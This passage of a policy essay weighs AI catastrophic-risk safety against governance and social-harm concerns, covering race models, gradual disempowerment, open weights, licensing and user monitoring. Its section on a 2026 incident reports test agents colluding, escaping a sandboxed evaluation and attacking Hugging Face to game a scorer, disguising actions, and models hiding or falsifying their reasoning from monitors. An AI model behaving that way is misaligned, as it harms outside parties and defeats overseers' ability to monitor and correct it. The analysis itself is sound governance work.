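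A simpler explanation is how many businesses each law affects. SB 53 places its main duties on a few very rich developers, most of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Colorado's law applied to employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and hospitals throughout the state, and SB 7 would have applied to workplaces throughout California. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, recommending it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier. A law that few businesses have to obey provokes less opposition, which gives rules on catastrophe a political advantage over rules on discrimination, whatever legislators think of the two dangers.

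Europe's delay fits that explanation too, though it is better evidence for the critics than anything in Colorado. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both groups of rules. The EU chose to delay only the rules for high-risk uses, which protect people like the rejected applicant. The Commission's reason was practical, since the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. By then, the rules for general-purpose models were already in force.

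xAI's conduct comes closest to the critics' account. Musk has warned of human extinction for years, and he publicly supported SB 1047. His company signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, rejecting the chapters on transparency and copyright, and then sued to stop Colorado's law on discrimination. One would expect this from a firm that accepts rules about catastrophe and resists the rest, but the pattern is unusual. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 but later signed the whole European code.

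## Why might safety and governance depend on each other?

American legislators have mostly dealt with catastrophic risks and discrimination in separate laws, so keeping them apart is clearly possible. Some people think it is a mistake. Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that both kinds of risk have global consequences and that governments should address both. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the two depend on each other, since unrelated problems such as malaria and road accidents can both deserve attention. Showing dependence requires explaining why work on one side fails, or achieves much less, without work on the other.

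Four arguments try to show that safety and governance depend on each other. They concern whose values an aligned system serves, how anyone can check that a company has followed a rule, how competition affects caution, and whether many smaller harms could leave a society unable to cope with a crisis.

### Whose values an aligned system serves

If alignment research succeeded completely, every AI system would do exactly what its owner intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to worry about what this would do to a government's police and army. Even a dictator needs people to staff these forces. If he antagonises them too much, they may overthrow him or stand aside while others do, and individual officers can refuse an order. Machines that carry out every order would weaken both limits on his power, and the more reliably engineers had made them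 obey, the weaker those limits would be. The same could happen in a company. A fraud that needs 200 employees may fail because one of them talks to a journalist, and replacing them with obedient AI agents would remove that risk.

Someone has to decide whom a system should obey and what it should refuse to do, and no experiment can settle that. Leaving this to each user is also a decision, because it gives the most power to whoever can afford the most AI. Wang objects that talk of existential safety treats humanity as a single subject, and asks whether a system that discriminates in ordinary use counts as misaligned. On the narrow definition of alignment, a hiring system that does what the employer wants is aligned, even if it discriminates against applicants.

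The research depends less on this decision than the argument implies. People can study how to make a system follow instructions reliably before anyone has agreed whose instructions it should follow. The decision becomes unavoidable when someone puts the system to use.

Governance depends on alignment more directly. A parliament could require police robots to refuse unlawful orders, but the law would achieve little if engineers couldn't make the robots refuse reliably. The engineers would also have to keep the robots from mistaking a lawful shutdown order for one they may refuse.

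### Rules that nobody can check

Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure speed. Many of the properties of AI that legislators would like to regulate can't yet be measured in a comparable way. Developing those measurements is part of technical AI governance, the technical work that helps people make and enforce rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) discusses the field's unsolved problems.

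Suppose a law forbids companies from deploying any agent that attacks outside computers in more than one in a million tasks. A company runs 1,000 test tasks and sees no attacks. With 95 percent confidence, this result rules out only attack rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the legal limit. To show that the agent meets the limit, the company would need about three million tasks without an attack. The tasks would also have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

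The company could truthfully say that no test had found a violation, and the regulator couldn't prove there was one. Neither would know whether the company had fulfilled its legal duty. Legislators can avoid this by regulating something easier to check, as California and New York did when they based duties on computing power, revenue and whether a company follows its own published framework. But a company can pass all of those checks with a dangerous model.

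Not every rule needs a new test, however. A court that awards damages for an attack has to establish what happened, but it doesn't have to estimate how often the same thing would happen in a million tasks. An inspector or a whistleblower may be enough to enforce a ban on using AI for a particular purpose. Governance depends on technical measurement mainly where a rule is meant to prevent harm from a system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

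### How competition reduces caution

A company that knows how to make its systems safer may still not do so if doing so would mean losing to a less careful rival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe this with a simple mathematical model in "Racing to the Precipice", which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises and builds on.

In the model, several teams compete to develop transformative AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how quickly it could develop the technology without precautions. Each then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which can be read as the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

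Suppose laboratory A has a capability of 1.2 and laboratory B has 0.9. If both choose full safety, A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.1, so A wins and there is no disaster. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3. If B cares only about winning, it will prefer a 60 percent chance of the prize to no chance. A can foresee this and cut its own safety, and B can respond with further cuts. B's highest possible score is 0.9, with no precautions, so A has to lower its safety to just under 0.3 to be sure of staying ahead. A still wins, as it would have with full safety on both sides, but the probability of disaster has risen from zero to about 70 percent.

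The result depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose each laboratory considers a rival's safe victory half as good as its own. A can then keep its safety at 0.6. B would have to lower its safety to just below 0.3 to overtake A, and a 30 percent chance of its own safe victory is worth no more to B than a 60 percent chance of A's. The table gives the probability of disaster for two leads.

| Value of a rival's safe victory (own victory = 1) | A leads by 0.1 | A leads by 0.3 |
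|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 0% |

In each case, A's safety equals its lead divided by one minus the value of a rival's victory, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead makes the race safer, and so does giving the loser a larger share of the benefits. One way to do this is a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. At least in this model, how a society divides the gains from AI can affect how carefully companies build it.

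If laboratory A's researchers insisted on full safety, laboratory B could win by doing less safety work, so the amount each does depends partly on agreements or rules that bind both. The model exaggerates this dependence by assuming a single winner. Several companies can sell rival AI systems at the same time, and some customers will pay more for a reliable one.

Competitors may not slow down even when the possible disaster is very bad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage. In this model, the players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because waiting protects a competitor from its own mistakes but not from a rival's.

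*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases several risks, that the rewards may be smaller than supporters think, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a country that understood its own interests would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

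These objections concern whether a race is inevitable. They don't challenge the claim that racing reduces safety, which is a central assumption of *Against racing to AGI*. But if countries are wrong to think that racing is in their interest, governance might be easier. Governments would still have to persuade and reassure each other, which is hard, but they wouldn't have to force anyone to act against their own interests.

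### How smaller harms could add up

The arguments about values, measurement and competition would apply even to someone who cared only about catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later compared ethics and safety papers with Gyevnár, tries to connect catastrophe with the social harms that ethics researchers study. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses:

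- **Decisive risk** is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to pursue some harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips.
- **Accumulative risk** comes from a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

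She illustrates accumulative risk with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fake content has made it very hard to know what to believe. Governments watch everyone, and few people trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

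In this scenario, a healthier society might have repaired the grids and recovered, so people concerned about survival would have a reason to care about social-impact priorities such as unemployment, surveillance and public trust before any crisis. Kasirzadeh proposes separate tools for the two kinds of risk: central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

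One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19's spread from one region into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how quickly trouble can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for an unrecoverable collapse.

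The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it is realistic and gives people a reason to build better monitoring. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Without them, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, or whether a given rise in unemployment brings collapse any closer. The example also depends heavily on its trigger, since blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even in a society with full employment and reliable news.

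Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no trigger. They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well now because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions depend on them. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, governments tax citizens' earnings, and officials and soldiers carry out the state's decisions. If AI does all this work better, firms and governments that keep people in charge will tend to lose out to those that don't. Institutions would then have less reason to provide what people want, just as governments that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens.

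People could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. In the milder version they stay fairly rich, but in the worse one AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

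Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track this kind of change, for example by measuring AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

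Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out conflict and resistance. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. How people interpret a technology can also change what happens. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could produce movements and laws that change how it develops long before the predicted loss of control.

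This criticism is good but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and when she describes citizens resisting surveillance, she expects governments to respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of replacing people. That could happen, but it isn't guaranteed. American voters rejected the industry's position on nearly all of 2026's local data-centre ballot measures, despite its money. Jedlička's argument doesn't imply a safe future either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social disruption.

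If social harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, people worried about catastrophe have a reason to care about some of them. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social harms have existential implications. Mass unemployment and the collapse of public trust plausibly do, but an unfair hiring test is much less likely to, unless it is part of something far larger.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents tried to break into software inside a supposedly sealed environment.

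OpenAI invited three people to investigate: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

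The agents' main aim was to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the messages. The effort was also pointless, because the agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted. They wrongly thought it would check how they had obtained them.

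METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group, though some refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent sent it the message "GO", which it treated as permission.

The agents' behaviour was bad for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the public alike, so it was a failure of alignment in the narrowest sense and had little to do with disagreement about whose values AI should serve. Consent was still an issue, because OpenAI ran the tests while Hugging Face and its customers bore some of the risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe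 experiments. Better alignment would make such accidents rarer, but it wouldn't determine who may impose the remaining risk on whom.

Measurement is where the incident best supports the idea that safety and governance need each other. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. It later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. The technology to catch the problem existed, at least in an earlier form, but OpenAI lacked a rule about when to use it and whom to tell.

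The results also depended heavily on how OpenAI ran the test. After the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. If a law only required companies to test their models, a company could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result from the same model.

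Outsiders had even more trouble measuring what had happened. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but couldn't run the internal model mainly responsible. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also acknowledged that they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though only in small tests. The team had so much material that it relied on AI agents, often unreliable ones, to read most of it.

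METR has asked for more access in future investigations, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company can grant this access voluntarily, but it can also refuse when the findings are likely to be embarrassing. Reliable measurement therefore also depends on governance to give investigators a right to the evidence.

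Legal power doesn't guarantee access either. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, investigators who were invited in saw far more than the state obtained by subpoena.

**Competition.** The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but a court hasn't yet tested that claim. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on missing safeguards and poor communication between teams. Both could be true, since a company in a hurry is more likely to skip a safeguard.

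Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Precautions seem to slow a company down, as the race model assumes. But a team that cared only about winning would not have paused, though OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid a second scandal.

The lawsuit could change the incentives. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing that METR used in its six-day investigation.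 A court could count violations quite differently, and an order to give up profits or change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

The intrusion showed that agents can carry out a complicated cyberattack without human direction, and a cyberattack is the trigger in Kasirzadeh's accumulation scenario. But one intrusion isn't enough to test a theory about decades of social decline, and the response was the kind of resistance that Jedlička says such scenarios leave out: Hugging Face cut off the agents, OpenAI tightened its safeguards, and attorneys general demanded answers.

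### Is loss of control still speculative?

Present harms and loss of control are no longer separate kinds of failure. Critics in 2023 contrasted them because present harms had identifiable victims, while they considered loss of control speculation about machines that didn't exist. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped its control and broken into another company, where they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, other systems, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

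Both sides of the old argument can describe this event in their own terms. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI used the same phrase. California's complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of AI systems running amok, and the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state sued under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so it didn't need a theory of superintelligence or a scientific test for misalignment. It may need some kind of measurement later, because a judge who orders OpenAI to end a nuisance will have to decide when it has ended.

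Other state officials also treated the incident as an ordinary matter of public protection. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* warns that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot harms children and deceives adults, including by coaching people to kill themselves. State officials can evidently pursue a company over out-of-control agents and over vulnerable users in the same year. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, which, if true, is a reason to regulate the other laboratories too.

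The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power over anyone. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in different circumstances. People who expect a catastrophe can reasonably point out that the agents ignored limits they had recognised, and that future agents will be more capable. But the incident doesn't show how we would get from a stolen dataset to the end of humanity. Loss of control already causes harm on a small scale, though harm on the largest scale is still speculative. The same is true of job loss, which has already hurt some workers but hasn't made most people economically unnecessary.

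### Can two fields need each other and stay separate?

The main objection to all four arguments is that two fields can depend on each other and still be separate. Plumbers who keep a city's water clean and doctors who recognise cholera make each other's work easier, but plumbing isn't a branch of medicine. Likewise, an engineer who monitors AI agents and a lawyer who drafts a requirement to report the agents' misbehaviour need each other's results, but they don't need the same training, employer or conferences.

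People in safety and governance can work together without agreeing on what safety means. Wang calls the word a "boundary object", a loose idea that different groups can share while each understands it differently. He also warns that this can hide political choices. For example, people can support limits on chip exports as a safety measure when they mainly want to compete with China, and then forget to ask whether more tension with China makes a catastrophe more likely.

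The objection is right, but the practical point still holds. Anyone who expects technical research alone to make AI safe has to explain why companies would use the results when their rivals don't, and anyone who relies on regulation alone has to explain how officials would know whether a company had complied. Institutions can address both problems without merging the fields if someone is responsible for the work between them, such as deciding which experiments need monitoring and who may inspect the records.

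These arguments connect technical means with institutional means more firmly than they connect the two fields' ends. Someone who wants only to prevent catastrophe has reason to care about measurement, competition, and the danger that obedient machines would help a tyrant. That person could employ as many lawyers as engineers and still never work on discrimination. Only the argument about accumulation connects the two sets of ends, and it does so for harms that might weaken a whole society. It offers little to an applicant whom a hiring test rejects because her disability makes her slow with a mouse, so the case for protecting her has to rest on what the test does to her.

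## Where do the two sets of aims conflict, and which policies serve both?

Preventing a catastrophe and protecting a rejected job applicant are different aims, but most policies that advance one don't affect the other. A few policies advance one and hinder the other. The main ones concern open model weights, licensing, monitoring users, and withholding new models or developing them more slowly.

### Open weights

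A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. When a company publishes the weights, a hospital can use the model without sending patients' records to anyone, a small firm can adapt it to a neglected language, and a university can test it for bias without asking the developer's permission. The harm falls on people who are later attacked with the model's help. An attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't cut off the attacker's access by closing an account.

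How much this adds to the danger depends partly on what the attacker could have done anyway. In 2023, the roundtable on misuse at Bletchley Park thought that models like GPT-4 made attacks only slightly easier for unskilled people, but today's models are much stronger. The danger also depends on whether anyone can keep capable models out of circulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such models to stay widely available, so they want other defences besides aligning models and limiting who can have them. If they are right, a country that bans open weights deprives its own hospitals and universities of them while attackers download a foreign model. If governments could keep the most dangerous weights private, a ban might prevent deaths that no later defence could. People with the same values can therefore disagree about open weights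 because they disagree about what governments can enforce.

Better design reduces this conflict. A developer can offer a model through its own service for six months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights afterwards. It can also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or let universities study a closed model under supervision. A clear advantage of waiting is that a company can't take weights back once it has published them. The conflict remains for any model so dangerous that no delay would make publication safe. The hospital would then have to rely on the developer's service and accept its prices and its handling of patients' data.

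### Licensing

A licensing scheme requires companies to get government permission before they train or release certain models. The MONITOR Act, one of the three federal proposals before Congress, would require approval before release. Licensing benefits everyone a disaster might harm, because officials can stop a dangerous model in time, but it may hurt smaller developers and their customers. If the tests and paperwork for approval cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on approval, while one with $40 million would spend half. If small developers gave up, customers would have fewer suppliers.

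No American regulator has licensed frontier models, so nobody can yet measure how licensing affects competition. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that existing legal powers aren't enough for full oversight, and that in nearly all cases the executive shouldn't create a comprehensive licensing programme without Congress. Legislators would therefore have to decide which companies need a licence, and the largest companies can afford the most lobbyists to influence that decision.

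A law can exempt small developers, or make large ones pay for the regulator, as New York's RAISE Act does. But an exemption based on revenue becomes less safe as training gets cheaper, because a small company may eventually be able to build a model that only a large one could once afford. A better law would base developers' duties on how dangerous the model is and use public money to test models from companies that can't pay.

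If only two companies know how to control their most capable models, even a well-designed strict licensing scheme leaves the public with two suppliers. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in major AI firms, with equal representation on their boards, and possibly to pay dividends to the public. His proposal is meant to address the concentration of wealth, not licensing specifically. It would share the profits of a concentrated industry, but it would also give the government a financial reason to approve the models it is supposed to judge.

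### Monitoring users

A company that runs a model as a service can scan conversations for people planning a biological attack or a cyberattack. This helps protect possible victims, but users lose some privacy. A few users lose much more, because attackers are rare and the software sometimes flags innocent people.

A scanner that is right about nearly everyone can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical service with 100 million users, 100 are planning an attack. The scanner catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000. That is still about 10,000 innocent people, many of whom might be nurses, biology students or journalists, and only about 1 percent of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. If a second check cut the false alarms to one per million users without missing any of the 99, about half of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

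Companies have reasons besides security to monitor users. A chatbot company can hardly follow the procedure for suicidal users that California's SB 243 requires without analysing what people write. So privacy advocates and child-safety advocates could disagree about monitoring, even though both work on present harms.

A company can reduce the harm to privacy by searching conversations only for a few severe dangers, deleting everything else quickly, and requiring a court order before it gives a conversation to the police. Even with these limits, the company can still read users' conversations. But some of the danger comes from the models themselves, and a company can monitor its models during internal tests without exposing any customer's conversations. OpenAI could have used such monitoring to catch the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

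Policies on open weights and on monitoring also affect each other. Nobody can watch what a person does with a model on a private computer, so a ban on open weights would push people who want privacy towards services that scan their conversations.

### Restricted release and slower development

In November 2026, the news site Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

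Some of their reasons concern how companies train and check models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, makes capable models better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading a model's written reasoning, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed. The sources, who are anonymous, describe a debate rather than a decision. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

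Keeping a model internal and slowing its development are different policies that harm different people. Keeping it internal prevents outsiders from misusing it but leaves the public exposed to accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model, and Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company also gains a research tool that no university or competitor has. People worried about concentrated power therefore have a strong objection to this policy, which should only partly reassure people worried about loss of control.

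A company can share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that a mathematician had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Some insiders want to extend this approach by giving outsiders access to products for science, mathematics and business while keeping the underlying model inside the company. This would restore some of the lost benefits, but the company would still choose which questions the model worked on, and a famous proof brings more prestige than a cheap test for a disease that mostly affects poor people. Requiring the company to give some computing time to projects chosen by an independent panel would help.

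Slower development also protects people from accidents inside the company, and it could give workers time to retrain or find another job. But the delay hurts people waiting for something a better model might provide, such as a cure. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

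Delaying new AI models might set medicine back less than it seems. On one view, clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold up new treatments. If doctors already have more promising drugs than they can test, a model that finds more of them six months late may delay few cures. But the same reasoning makes a delay less useful to workers, because an employer that takes years to adopt existing models can keep replacing people with them long after development of new ones has stopped. Those workers might get more from notice periods and paid retraining than from a pause in development.

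A company that slows down alone may fall behind, as in the race model. Sam Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Such limits would be fairer if they applied only to the most capable models and left smaller companies free to catch up. Otherwise, today's leaders could use the limits to keep their lead.

Policy design therefore reduces each conflict considerably but eliminates none of them. The remaining conflict is worst for the most dangerous models, because governments have the best reasons to let only a few actors control them.

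### Tools that both sides can use

Many policies can serve both sets of aims, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside audits, liability and resilience (a society's ability to keep working and recover when something fails).

| Policy | How it helps against catastrophe | How it helps with social impact | What the two sides could disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Officials learn that an agent escaped a test | Officials learn that software wrongly stopped people's benefits | Which incidents count |
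| Whistleblower protection | An engineer can report a hidden danger | A sales manager can report that a hiring product discriminates | Which employees and harms it covers |
| Outside audits | Auditors test for help with weapons and for deception | Auditors test for bias and misuse of personal data | What the auditors test |
| Liability | Developers have a reason to prevent disasters | An injured person can get compensation | Who can sue, and for what |
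| Resilience | A city can keep its water running during a cyberattack | A city can keep its water running when ordinary software fails | Who pays |

A shared tool can still serve only one set of aims, which is why the last column matters. California's SB 53 requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but both provisions concern catastrophic risks. An auditor who checks whether a model can help make a pathogen won't find out whether it ranks disabled applicants unfairly.

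Adding discrimination complaints to an existing reporting system would be cheaper than building another one, which is a good argument for cooperation. But an office with ten employees that received 10,000 complaints about refused benefits for every report of an escaped agent might overlook the agent, or might put all the complaints aside to look for agents. It would need separate staff for the two kinds of report, even if both were filed on the same form.

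Resilience is the policy that requires the least agreement about AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves from its risks. A water company that keeps manual controls and trained staff can respond to a criminal, a rogue agent or a software error without knowing which it is facing. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to be central, with alignment as one of several defences.

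Resilience has limits, though. Backup pumps don't help much against a new pathogen, and people who expect superintelligence doubt that ordinary defences would stop it. Resilience can also move costs from the companies that create a risk to the towns that must prepare for it. A levy on large developers would deal with this better than asking every water company to raise its prices.

### Cooperation without agreement

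Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who work on AI policy, proposed that the two sides use an incompletely theorized agreement, a term from constitutional law for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since its supporters didn't share a theory of where rights come from. Stix and Maas think this approach suits AI because some policy decisions are urgent and the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon.

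Two people could support the same limits on systems that manipulate users, one to protect consumers now and the other out of fear that a future government could use such systems to make its rule permanent. They could agree on the wording of the law even if they disagree about superintelligence.

Stix and Maas also worry that public quarrels can weaken a field's influence. They contrast nanotechnology researchers, who had a bitter dispute in 2003, with the technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. The missile experts stayed agreed on specific goals, persuaded officials, and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. The comparison gives some support to the worry, but the Cold War governments had their own reasons to sign, so the experts' unity may have mattered less than the comparison implies.

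They recognise that such agreements can break when circumstances change, and that a premature agreement can cut off a conversation that might have led to a better policy. Agreement on a vague principle may be worst of all, because two groups that both want "responsible AI" have agreed on almost nothing. If they instead agree on the same certification test, a legislature can enact it.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that the two sides discuss their disagreement openly, using ordinary risk management methods. They place each risk on a matrix by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. A government can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it (for example through insurance) or end the activity that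 causes it. Its responses should be proportionate to each risk and fit together.

They compare this with a chemical company whose managers face both toxic spills this year and the long-term loss of their business model. A competent board would plan for both. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that taking one risk seriously means dismissing the other. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on each, because the company probably has decent records of spills, while nobody has comparable data on human extinction. People who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and people who compare it to an asteroid strike would fill in the matrix differently, but they would at least have to state their estimates, which is more useful than accusing each other of bad motives.

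Some critics would reject the exercise because they regard the choice of which risks to measure as political. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, who described people worried about existential risk as "not natural allies" of people worried about present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would fill in a matrix, though they see a slim chance of a truce on subjects such as audits and military AI.

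An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after GPT-4's release makes a bolder case for a coalition. It argues that both kinds of harm come from the power of a few unaccountable companies. These companies impose the risk and the public has little say, whether today's systems are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. The essay therefore urges the two sides to campaign together to limit that power through lawsuits, competition law and public pressure, even if they still disagree about the technology.

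This gives the sides a common opponent, which an incompletely theorized agreement doesn't. But one reader objected that the size of the danger still matters. If AI poses no risk of extinction, its benefits may outweigh its harms, just as wind farms can be worth building despite harming some wildlife. In that case, someone might want to restrict a biased product and leave the rest of the industry alone. The essay mainly persuades people who already think the companies are taking unacceptable risks. It is also of little help with harms caused by others, such as a small employer that uses a cheap hiring test badly.

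Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation, STABL, for people who expect AI to transform society but think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They are not proposing a coalition against the companies. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. AI executives who expect superintelligence to sweep those obstacles away share a position on the chart with some of the industry's strongest critics, who expect the same and therefore want to slow capabilities down. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want to make technology fit them.

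The position between them is the "missing quadrant" of the title, where people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. It builds on an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet, both transformative but under human control. The chart's main attraction is that it doesn't divide safety from ethics, so someone can work on biological defences and on labour markets from the same starting point. A coalition could still be hard to build there. The chart places a union that opposes driverless lorries among the defenders of fixed institutions, and its members may not like being told that they stand in the way of progress.

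### The campaigns against preemption

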